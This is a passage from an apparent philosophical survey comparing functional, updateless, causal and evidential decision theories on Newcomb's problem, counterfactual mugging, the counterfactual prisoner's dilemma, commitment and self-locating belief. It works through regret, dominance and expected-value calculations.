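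Proponents make this reply in an aside on dominance. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. Causal theorists argue that taking both boxes dominates taking only B, because anyone who takes only B leaves $1,000 behind whether B is full or empty. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz traces the argument to a general principle that no one should choose an act knowing that a particular alternative would leave them better off.

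The two sides disagree about what would have happened if the agent had taken both boxes. The critic changes only her physical action and keeps the predictor's forecast the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. They think she should instead imagine her decision procedure having a different output, in which case the forecast changes too and box B is probably empty. If she compares the options this way, taking only B is the dominant choice.

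EDT has its own version of dominance. If one gene both inclined people to smoke and caused cancer, as in the hypothesis Fisher considered, not smoking would be good news about the gene. Not smoking would therefore "dominate" by EDT's comparison, although it would not prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every theory of this kind has its own notion of dominance, and that none of these notions is a neutral test.

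### What Fiona thinks in front of the full box

Fiona, the proponents' example of someone who follows FDT, can see the million in box B. She reasons that her present thoughts are the procedure she runs on seeing a full box. The predictor has forecast that procedure's output, and her body acts on it only if the box really is full. If the output were to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have left B empty, and she would be facing an empty box and running a different procedure. She calculates that taking both boxes has an expected value $979,010 lower than taking only B, so she leaves the $1,000.

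So if a critic asks Fiona what she would have got by taking both boxes, she answers "probably $1,000", although both of them can see the million. The figures below show the regret that each side's comparison implies, assuming, as before, that Fiona would take both boxes if she saw that B was empty and that Omega is never wrong.

| | Regret if the forecast stays fixed | Regret if the forecast changes with the choice |
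|---|---|---|
| B seen full: take only B | $1,000 | $0 |
| B seen full: take both | $0 | $979,010 |
| Tails seen: pay | $100 | $0 |
| Tails seen: refuse | $0 | $4,950 |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "avoid making decisions they will immediately regret". This is false if regret means post-observation regret, but true if it means the ex ante loss of the policy.

Fiona's lack of regret by her own measure is no evidence for FDT, just as a causal theorist's is no evidence for CDT. Any rule can look free of regret if its follower measures regret by the rule's own scores. Yudkowsky and Soares mention, for another purpose, a silly rule that tells people to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would have no regrets either, if the only thing they regretted was picking an option later in the alphabet.

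The claim matters in cases where a theory can't satisfy even its own measure. Pruss (2025) describes a fairly realistic one. An agent may take one of two closed boxes, and a predictor has put $1,000 in the one he expects her to leave. He only has to be better than chance, so suppose he is right 60% of the time. Once she has decided on box A, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the money is in B. If she follows CDT, she then values B at $600 and A at $400, so she regrets her decision by $200 before she opens either box. The same happens if she decides on B. If she follows FDT, she thinks that the money would probably have been in A if her procedure had chosen B. Both boxes are then worth $400 to her, so she has no regret, provided that the forecast depends on her decision procedure and not on some other clue, such as which hand she writes with.

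### What this comparison costs

To compare her options, Fiona has to imagine that B is empty while she is looking at a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but answer that causal theorists imagine impossible things too. If earlier events settle everything, an agent can do only one thing, so any other act she considers is impossible. And if the predictor is perfect, a causal theorist who imagines acting differently has to imagine the predictor making a mistake.

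This answer works for a perfect predictor but is weaker for one who is right 99% of the time. If an agent takes both boxes when B is full, that predictor has made one of his occasional errors. The critic imagines a rare outcome that fits everything Fiona can see, while Fiona imagines one that conflicts with what she sees.

Schwarz adds that the critic is comparing the options in the ordinary way. If a box is empty and nothing the agent does affects its contents, the natural answer to "what would she get if she took it?" is "nothing". He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and instead say that she should evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it.

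Schwarz also doubts that it makes sense to suppose FDT's output were different. FDT's output for a given problem is a mathematical fact, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. If FDT recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends taking both would let one derive both that B is empty and that B holds a million. Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people can think about how others will predict them.

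A proponent could also stop arguing about the word "would" and agree that Fiona regrets leaving the $1,000, in the ordinary sense, and would have had more money by taking it. The proponent would then have to argue that a rational agent need not try to keep this kind of regret small.

### Glad to have $1,000

One argument is that an agent can have no regret and still do badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Carl, who follows CDT and faces closed-box Newcomb with a perfect predictor. He takes both boxes and gets $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only B, he says he would have left with nothing, and adds, "I sure am glad I two-boxed." By the critic's measure he has no regret, while Fiona, who takes only B, gets $1,000,000 and has a regret of $1,000.

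So a small regret isn't a sign of having done well. But critics claim only that it is irrational to choose what one is sure to regret, which doesn't imply that people who avoid regret get rich. Carl is also right that box B was empty and that taking only B would have given him nothing.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent who resembles Carl is the one who would refuse to pay and whose coin lands heads. Omega gives her nothing, while someone who would have paid gets $10,000. She has no act to regret because Omega never asked her for anything. If the coin lands tails, the agent who refuses has no regret and is $100 richer than the one who pays. Carl's story therefore supports having the policy of paying, but it doesn't show that a person who has seen tails does better by paying.

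### Wishing to be another kind of agent

Critics usually talk about regretting an act, but an agent can also regret the rule she chooses by. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, argues that causal decision theorists regret their rule. He quotes a conversation from Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) between Rachel, who took the $1,000 and got nothing else, and Irene, who refused it and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should admit that she does, but only because she wishes she had Irene's options, with a million on offer. Rachel still thinks that either type of person should take the extra $1,000.

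Yudkowsky replies that nobody should claim to be more rational than someone they envy only for her choice. Rachel might reasonably envy Irene's genes if Omega rewarded genes. But Omega rewards everyone he expects to take only box B, whatever reasoning leads them to it. Yudkowsky's advice is "Just do the act you envy." He also finds it odd that Rachel would be glad to discover a good argument for taking one box, since it would lead her to take that box and get the money. People normally reason to learn which choice is best, not in the hope of being persuaded to make a particular one.

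He then raises the stakes, much as MacAskill does in Bomb, but to make the other side uncomfortable. A parent's daughter has a disease that is usually fatal. Box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the two serums work independently, a parent who takes only B has about a 94% chance of curing her, and one who takes both has about a 21% chance. A parent who takes only B and finds it full may regret leaving A behind, but taking both would have raised her chance only from 95% to 96%, so few parents would care much about avoiding that regret.

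Yudkowsky's advice suits closed-box Newcomb, where an agent who takes only B will almost certainly find the million. It is much less useful once the agent has seen the facts. Someone who takes both boxes when B is full has $1,001,000, the most anyone can get, and has nobody to envy. Someone who sees that B is empty may envy people who see it full, but if she copies them and leaves the $1,000, she gets nothing. After tails, an agent who refuses is better off than one who pays. She may envy a payer whose coin landed heads, but that person did nothing she could copy. Omega gave the payer money because of what the payer would have done on tails. The refuser envies a disposition, and Joyce's reply for Rachel applies again.

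To argue that the envy is relevant, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a different visit, in which Omega tells the agent that he would have given her $10,000 but worked out that she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. The commenter concludes that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y should do X when Y happens. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed tails, so the two visits are no longer equally likely. Paying would show that she is the sort of person who pays, but she would want to be that person for the sake of the $10,000, which she already knows she won't get.

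### Rules that their followers want to keep

A decision rule is reflectively stable if the people who follow it never wish to replace it. CDT is not reflectively stable. Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's problem twice, once with a predictor who examined her on Sunday and once with a predictor who will examine her on Tuesday. If she could change her rule, she would change it to take only box B against the second predictor, because the change would cause him to fill box B. She would still take both boxes against the first. So she has a reason to replace CDT, but not with FDT, which would have her take only box B both times.

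Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that implies its followers should abandon it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice, though it deserves some credit for revealing its own flaws. They report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational person may want to abandon her decision rule. On that view, a rule can be good to have even when it leads to bad choices, just as a hot temper can be useful in a negotiation without making angry decisions wise.

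Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in "fair" problems. Informally, these are problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They need this restriction because anybody would want to follow EDT if a mind reader paid $1,000,000 to everyone who did. Their main example is mechanical blackmail. When the program runs by mistake and Fiona gets the demand, she doesn't want to switch to CDT for long enough to pay the $1,000, because she still calculates that paying is the worse policy.

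But if she refuses, she loses $1,000,000 that she could have saved for $1,000, and she is content with her rule, just as Carl is content with his act. Each measures success in a way that makes the loss acceptable, so if Carl's contentment doesn't show that he chose well, hers doesn't either.

Schwarz describes a case in which it seems natural for a follower of FDT to wish he had followed CDT. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a follower of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the case unfair because the outcome depends on what his father did. But the man already exists, and making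 himself miserable does not cause his existence.

Schwarz also suggests that an agent who regrets being the kind of person she is might need different desires, not a different theory. In blackmail, a follower of CDT who would rather ruin the blackmailer than give in will refuse to pay, and people who know this will leave her alone. Similarly, an agent who valued acting as she would have promised at more than $100 could pay Omega under CDT, with no regret by the critic's measure. But this changes the case, because the dispute is about an agent who cares only about the money. Schwarz says that the agent he would design, who follows CDT and cares about others, would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

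### A loss already counted

Proponents can answer the critic more directly with UDT, which evaluates a choice by its policy's expected value under the agent's prior probabilities. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 after accounting for the risk of losing $100, so a critic who points to the $100 lost after tails is counting that loss twice.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives a more familiar example. A lottery company has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. Its staff call at a woman's house while she is out, and her friend Bob buys a ticket for her. It loses, and he asks her to pay him back. Several people in the discussion thought she owed him the $100, because the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Others answered that she has a long friendship to protect, and that it isn't clear whether Bob would have handed over a winning ticket only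 if he expected her to pay for a losing one. If she has no friendship to protect and Bob has no way of knowing about her refusal, the example is much closer to Omega's offer, but it is also less clear that she owes him the money.

The reply also depends on when the agent does the calculation. In Nesov's version she first hears of the offer after the coin has landed, so she could not value the policy beforehand. Under UDT she uses the probabilities she had before she knew the result, but she has to treat some of her knowledge as part of her prior. Suppose Omega uses the first digit of pi instead of a coin. He asks her for $100 because the digit is odd, and says he would have given her $10,000 if it had been even. Hardly anyone would pay, because few people would use a prior on which pi might begin with an even digit. If he uses the ten-thousandth digit, she can think of it as a coin toss until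 she looks it up. A defender of UDT needs a reason to count what she knew before looking and disregard what she knows afterwards. The policy's expected value of $4,950 can't be that reason, because it follows only if she has already decided to use the earlier probabilities.

The prior must also cover events that never happen. Another commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the agent's prior probability that No-mega visits her, with Omega visiting otherwise. The policy of paying is then worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. A follower of UDT can't defend paying by pointing out that Omega has turned up and No-mega hasn't, because she doesn't use what she observes to revise the probabilities by which she ranks policies. She would have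 to argue that her prior already favoured Omega.

### Does paying count as winning?

In his post, Yudkowsky gives a simpler standard, that rational agents should win. He says he can take only box B without believing that his choice affects its contents, and he tells causal theorists to "Pay attention to the money!"

Nesov presents counterfactual mugging as a sequel to that post, and ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a case that didn't happen is "an example of winning". The slogan doesn't settle this. An agent who has seen tails can also say that she needn't follow any particular way of reasoning, and can just keep the $100. If she judges by the money, everyone who refused after tails has $100 more than everyone who paid. A proponent will say that she should also count the people whose coins landed heads, which puts the payers ahead by $4,950 on average.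 Bomb involves the same disagreement, over whether to count the people who never see a bomb.

For this reason, critics say that proponents assume FDT when they measure success. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about the dominance argument, which they say only restates how CDT assesses options. They prefer to compare theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve in practice. But Schwarz's objection about blackmail applies to that comparison too, since an agent who can already see the million gets more by following CDT. If Schwarz is right, their reply to the dominance argument shows that regret is not an independent argument against paying, but their appeal to utility is not an independent argument for paying either.

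## Does an agent who avoids this regret end up worse off?

In counterfactual mugging, people who refuse to pay after seeing tails still end up $100 ahead of those who pay. Defenders of paying have therefore looked for cases where refusers end up with less money however the coin lands.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and Cousin_it, both LessWrong writers, independently thought of such a case. Omega, whose predictions are never wrong, tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks her for $100 either way. He then gives her $10,000 if he predicted that she would have paid had the coin landed on the other side.

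| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average post-observation regret | Ex ante loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $100 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $50 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $50 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $9,900 |

An agent who always pays gets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and one who always refuses gets nothing. Yet the agent who pays always has a regret of $100, because Omega has already predicted what she would do if the coin had landed the other way. If he predicted that she would pay, she gets $9,900 by paying but would get $10,000 by refusing. If he didn't, she loses $100 by paying but would lose nothing by refusing. She can be sure before the toss that she will have this regret.

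MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't forbid paying here, because the agent doesn't know what Omega forecast and so isn't certain of her payoffs. The case does count against the broader rule that one should never choose what one is sure to regret.

Leong's case takes its name from the prisoner's dilemma and most closely resembles a version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, in which the agent plays against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. They choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Followers of CDT defect because neither can influence the other, so they end up with $1,000 each. In Leong's case, the twins are the agent who has seen heads and the agent she would have been if the coin had landed tails. Schwarz finds some of FDT's recommendations insane,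 including cooperating with the twin, so Leong's case is unlikely to persuade critics who share his view.

A follower of CDT refuses Omega for the same reason that she defects. Followers of FDT and UDT pay, since each payment adds $4,950 to the value of the policy. Whether a follower of EDT pays depends on how strongly her choice on one side indicates what she would do on the other. Let c be the probability, given her choice, that she would have done the same on the other side. Paying is worth 10,000c − 100 dollars and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − c) dollars, so she pays if c is above 0.505. A comment on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, another post by Leong, makes the same point without the figures and adds that only a classical follower of CDT is sure to end up with nothing.

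That post replaces the coin with the ten-thousandth digit of pi. Omega asks the agent for $100 whether the digit is even or odd, and pays her $10,000 if he predicted that she would pay in the other case. Since the digit couldn't have been different, Leong takes Omega to be predicting how she would respond if told that it was. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 again. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses this digit, a defender of paying has to explain why the agent should still assign some probability to both even and odd after she has learned the digit. Here she comes out ahead by paying whatever the digit is, so the case for paying doesn't require any particular prior.

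*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong's later version, makes refusing much more costly. After tossing the coin, Omega writes down what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way and seals the paper in an envelope. He then explains the setup to her and asks for $1. Once she has decided, he opens the envelope, and if he wrote that she would have refused, he does $1 million of damage to her. An agent who always refuses therefore loses $1 million, compared with $1 for an agent who always pays.

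Leong intends this as a counterexample to the view that an agent should stop caring about situations her observations have ruled out. One reader replied that he would refuse, because the other side of the coin doesn't exist and so nobody could punish him there. But Omega punishes him on the side where he is, after opening the envelope and reading that he would have refused on the other side.

Another reader called CDT "vulnerable but not dominated" and asked why its supporters, who know that they lose in Omega's scenarios, should change their minds because of this one. They have little reason to, since a causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accepts that she will probably leave with less money, and she can say the same about the envelope as she does about the closed box. The case is harder for a critic who takes only box B when it is closed but objects to paying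 because the agent can foresee her regret. If he pays Omega here, he has to give up that objection.

### Does this settle the original mugging?

One participant in the discussion of Leong's case would pay in it but sees no reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. In Leong's case, the coin's result is as irrelevant to the decision as the colour of the walls would be if one twin sat in a green room and the other in a blue one. So if the agent pays on heads, she can infer that she would have paid on tails and that Omega is about to give her $10,000. She pays for her own benefit and needn't care about anyone she might have been. But in *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov stipulates that her paying changes nothing else in reality, so her only reason to pay there is what she would have gained on heads.

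Demski calls a case "all-upside" if following the best policy leaves the agent better off in the situation she is in, and "mixed-upside" if the benefit goes to someone she might have been instead. Leong's case is all-upside and counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside.

Leong accepted that paying in his case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original. He suggested a version in which Omega asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails, so that willingness to pay after one result no longer implies willingness to pay after the other. But $200 is not very different from $100, and an EDT agent who has seen tails would still pay if c were above 0.51.

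Her choices on heads and tails would no longer be closely linked if the amounts differed more. Suppose Omega asks for $9,000 on tails. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails, so she still does better than someone who always refuses. But a follower of EDT would now need c to be above 0.95, and refusing to give up $9,000 is little evidence of whether she would have refused to give up $100. If she treats the two choices as independent, paying after tails leaves her $9,000 poorer whatever Omega forecast, and it could have helped her only on heads. She is then in the same position as the agent in counterfactual mugging, so a critic can give her the same advice.

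### Bets that pay only those who would pay

Another case resembles an ordinary bet, which makes refusing to pay look less sensible. A reliable predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. He owes her $2 if she calls it correctly, and she owes him $1 if she doesn't. Neither can force the other to pay, and the bet has no effect on the rest of her life. If she wins, he pays only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost.

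If the predictor is always right, someone who pays her losses expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 for each dollar she stakes. Someone who would back out expects to gain nothing, because the predictor never pays her when she wins. But when the payer loses, she knows that backing out would leave her a dollar better off, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out. Although the payer regrets losing $1 on half her bets, someone who avoids this regret by backing out makes $0.50 less per bet on average.

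Paying one's losses in the bet is the better policy only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50.5% for paying Omega after tails in counterfactual mugging. If he is right with probability a, paying is worth a − 0.5 dollars on average and backing out is worth 1 − a dollars, because he sometimes mistakes a defaulter for a payer.

Suppose an agent makes 100 such bets, each with a different predictor who never errs. If she pays her losses, she expects to gain $50 in total, and her chance of finishing ahead is over 99.9%. If she always backs out, she is certain to finish with nothing. This is a reply to the objection that an average is no help to someone who has just lost, because the payer's advantage is now money she almost certainly has, rather than a benefit to someone she might have been. A follower of CDT still backs out each time, since her choice in one bet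 has no effect on the other predictors. She is right that each refusal saves her a dollar, but she misses out on the roughly $50 she could expect from paying.

With a suitable side bet, even a single meeting with Omega can bring a certain gain. In the LessWrong discussion where Cousin_it's version of the dilemma first appeared, a commenter supposes that people can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before he tosses it. An agent who would refuse to pay Omega bets X dollars on heads. She ends up with X dollars on heads and −X dollars on tails. One who would pay can bet X − 5,050 dollars on heads, or the corresponding amount on tails if this is negative. She then gets

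- 10,000 + (X − 5,050) = 4,950 + X dollars on heads;
- −100 − (X − 5,050) = 4,950 − X dollars on tails.

The payer finishes $4,950 ahead of the refuser whether the coin lands heads or tails. If X is zero, for example, she bets $5,050 on tails and finishes with $4,950 either way. No even-odds side bet can put the refuser ahead of her on both sides, because such bets don't change the sum of an agent's results on heads and tails, which is $9,900 for a payer and $0 for a refuser.

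Leong objected that the agent in counterfactual mugging has no notice of the offer, and that with notice she could commit herself to paying. This objection limits the argument, because she would have to know Omega's terms in advance to choose the right side bet. The side bet also doesn't remove her regret, since after tails she has won $5,050 and would keep all of it if she refused Omega. But the argument answers the suggestion that the $4,950 exists only as an average over people she will never be. Anyone who would pay, and who can trade the risk before the toss, can get $4,950 in cash whichever way the coin lands.

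### Paying not to look

These cases persuade people who already care about what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, but a follower of CDT can dismiss them. An agent seems to be in a more awkward position if she herself expects to lose by avoiding regret and will pay to prevent the loss.

Followers of EDT are in this position. They take only box B when it is closed but both boxes once they have seen inside. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in B unless she pays them $1. The predictor has forecast whether she will pay and which boxes she will take, and put the million in B if he expected her to take only B.

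If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because by then leaving the $1,000 would be a pure loss. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so at 99% accuracy she can expect $11,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only B and can expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look, to avoid a later choice that she would think correct when she made it.

Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent can expect to suffer from learning more. Economists normally assume that a fully rational agent never expects this, since she could always ignore what she learned. A follower of EDT can't ignore the million once she has seen it. A follower of FDT doesn't need a blindfold here, because she can plan to take only B whatever she sees, even if B is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that followers of FDT never assign information a negative value.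 This holds only if nobody rewards ignorance itself. If a predictor gave $1,000,000 to everyone he expected to keep their eyes shut, followers of FDT would keep theirs shut.

Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT has a worse problem than Optional Newcomb. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability on tails and 10% on heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light show red in any later round, and his captors then erase his memory. He knows he will choose the same way each time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, he thinks there is a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may be looking at a rigged light that tells him less, so the chance he assigns to torture falls to somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the dollar has no effect on the coin. (Isaacs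 and Levinstein acknowledge that this depends on disputed views about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in.)

John pays only for less alarming news, whereas the agent in Optional Newcomb pays to change what she will do later. Isaacs and Levinstein note that she would rather commit her later self, for free, to taking only B, so paying not to look is a substitute for that commitment. Followers of CDT don't need the substitute in this case, since they take both boxes whether they look or not. The $979,000 therefore counts against the combination of taking one box without looking and both after looking, and a causal theorist can blame the first of those choices.

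### Paying to commit in advance

Causal theorists pay for commitments in other cases. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't make her pay, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

An agent who would pay on arrival has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying. If death counts as a $1,000,000 loss, her expected loss is $10,990. An agent who wouldn't pay has a 99% chance of dying, for an expected loss of $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as in transparent Newcomb, where the agent also gives up $1,000 after someone has acted on a forecast that she would. Followers of CDT and EDT don't pay once they reach the city, because paying has a post-observation regret of $1,000.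 While they are still in the desert, they would give up almost anything to bind themselves to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that the presentation explains the difference, since dying in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, and cheating someone who saved your life feels immoral. If so, neither reaction is a reliable guide to what a self-interested agent should do.

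A follower of CDT pays to bind herself only where somebody will respond to the commitment, so her willingness to pay is not just a taste for self-control. She accepts a binding promise to take only box B if it takes effect before the predictor makes his forecast. But if a single condition causes both smoking and cancer, she turns down a binding promise not to smoke, because not smoking wouldn't prevent the cancer.

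Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to predictably act as if one had committed to it. Commitments take foresight and often money, and an agent who does what she would have committed to gets the same results without either. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory turns this idea into a rule. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone had made a prediction about her.

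A critic can accept everything here about the value of commitments and still reject the inference, because a commitment works by changing the agent's incentives or what others do. If the agent in counterfactual mugging had signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, she would pay after tails without regret. If she had bound herself before Omega's forecast, she would also have changed what he gave her on heads. An unbound agent who pays after tails loses the same money, but no contract made refusing worse for her, and her payment comes too late to affect the forecast.

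The significance of acting as though bound also varies between cases. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes only the closed box B will usually find it full, just as she would have if she had bound herself in time. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who refuses to pay after tails learns that she was not bound to pay, and the only consequence is that she keeps her $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their arguments about commitments and information rest on the claim that followers of FDT end up with more utility. In Parfit's desert this is a strong claim, because hardly anyone who would refuse to pay ever reaches the city. It is weaker after the coin lands tails, because it then depends on counting people who saw heads. The critic can compare the agent who sees tails to a homeowner who didn't buy fire insurance and whose house didn't burn down. Buying the insurance in January might have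 been wise, but that gives her no reason to send the company a premium in December. A defender will answer that this company would have paid out after a fire if it had expected her to send the premium, so her willingness to pay was her insurance. The critic will reply that this was a good reason to be willing in January, but it doesn't give her a reason to pay in December, when she knows there was no fire.

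## Can the agent be sure of what her observation tells her?

The homeowner can be sure in December that there was no fire. The agent in counterfactual mugging seems just as sure that the coin landed tails, because she is looking at it. But to find out what she would do on seeing tails, Omega might simulate her and show the simulated agent a coin that has landed tails. If the simulation has experiences like hers, she can't tell from the coin whether she is the real agent or the simulated one.

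Suppose Omega works like this. If the coin lands tails, he asks the real agent for $100. If it lands heads, he simulates her, tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the simulated one pays. Either way, exactly one agent sees tails, so an agent who sees tails should give herself even odds of being real. Paying costs the real agent $100 if she is real and brings the real agent $10,000 if she is the simulation. If she cares how much money the real agent ends up with, paying is worth

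0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing. The policy of paying had the same value before the toss, but here she has considered only what a single act would cause, given what she has seen. A follower of CDT would pay.

Refusing now has a post-observation regret of $4,950, and paying has none. If she pays and is real, she loses $100, but good bets sometimes lose. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because she doesn't know what either act would bring. A better-informed friend would tell her to pay if she is simulated and to refuse if she is real, so she can't predict his advice.

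The critic can still point out that if the simulation ends once the simulated agent has chosen, only the real agent will look back on having paid, and she will know that she lost $100. So the agent can foresee that if she looks back at all, she will wish she had refused. But when she chooses, she has only a 50% chance of being the real agent, who will look back. Arntzenius's principle that she should want now what she expects to want later doesn't settle the matter, because he sets aside beliefs about one's own place in the world.

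### What the argument assumes

If Omega's model of the agent has no experiences, she can infer from having experiences that she is real. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that a predictor might forecast someone accurately without simulating her, and mentions the possible reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. That is a strong claim, since people often correctly predict what a friend will order in a café without creating another conscious mind.

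But the agent doesn't have to be sure that Omega uses a simulation. Let q be the probability she gave this before the toss. When she sees tails, the odds that she is the simulation rather than the real agent are q to 1, so paying is worth more than refusing if q × $10,000 is more than $100. She should therefore pay unless she is at least 99% sure that Omega uses some other method.

She also has to care about the real agent's money. If she cares only about what happens to herself, whichever of the two she is, paying is worth 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50, because the simulation ends when she chooses and the simulated agent gets nothing from the $10,000. Saying that an agent "cares only about money" doesn't tell us whether she cares about her own money or the real agent's, since these preferences differ only when she is unsure who she is.

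Finally, she needs a rule for self-locating beliefs, or beliefs about which of several positions in the world she occupies. Even odds between being simulated and being real are natural if Omega runs the simulation only on heads. But he might run it before the toss, to have his forecast ready. Then an agent could see tails in three positions: as the simulation on heads, as the simulation on tails, or as the real agent on tails.

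Philosophers disagree about how to divide the probability among such positions. "Thirders" weight each position by how many agents one should expect to find in it, which here gives one third to each. "Halfers" keep heads and tails at 50% each and then split the 50% for tails between its two positions. On tails, the simulated agent's choice makes no difference to anyone's money. These are the values if Omega offers $10,000 on heads and asks for either $100 or $15,000 on tails:

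| Omega asks for | Policy of paying, before the toss | Paying, for a thirder | Paying, for a halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4,950 | $3,300 | $4,975 |
| $15,000 | −$2,500 | −$1,667 | $1,250 |

The thirder's figure is always two thirds of the policy's value, so she pays exactly when paying is the better policy. The halfer would pay $15,000 for a 50% chance of $10,000.

### Can CDT always reach the best policy this way?

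The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with box B closed. If the agent gives herself even odds of being the predictor's simulation, taking only B is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from this calculation and ask whether a follower of CDT with suitable self-locating beliefs can always choose the best policy. ("Anthropics" is the study of what people should infer from their own existence and position.)

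Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that an agent can follow the best policy without regretting it after she observes, provided that she is a thirder and that only exact copies of her depend on her policy. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and twins who only roughly match her. Their version of CDT includes a test like Jeffrey's, under which a policy is permitted if no act looks better to an agent who expects to follow it.

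The best policy passes the test because of how thirding weights positions. Suppose the agent shifts her policy slightly towards some act. This changes the policy's value, as judged before any observation, and each position where her choice matters contributes to the change in proportion to how often that position occurs. Thirding gives the positions the same weights, so the gain she expects from doing the act once is proportional to the change in the policy's value. No small shift improves the best policy, so an agent who follows it never expects to gain by switching to another act.

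Whether CDT with thirding permits the best policy depends on how the other party's behaviour varies with the agent's probability of doing an act. If the relationship is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, the other party behaves exactly as if they had simulated her choice a fixed number of times, and CDT permits the best policy. Other continuous relationships can be approximated by simulations, and as the number of simulations grows, some policy that CDT permits gets ever closer to the best. If the relationship is also differentiable, CDT permits the best policy itself.

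But CDT may permit bad policies too. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who chooses twice, with a drug that stops her remembering the first time. The agent gets 3 if everyone cooperates, 5 if only she defects, 2 if she defects and the twin defects at least once, and 0 if she cooperates and the twin defects at least once. The twin is less decisive than she is. Her behaviour is what it would be if she ran three simulations of the agent each time and copied the majority with probability 5/6. The agent therefore gives herself one chance in seven of being real and six in seven of being a simulation. CDT permits her three policies:

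| Probability that she cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best she could have, and the middle one is the worst. If a follower of CDT thinks she may be a simulation, the best policy becomes available to her, but this doesn't lead her to choose it.

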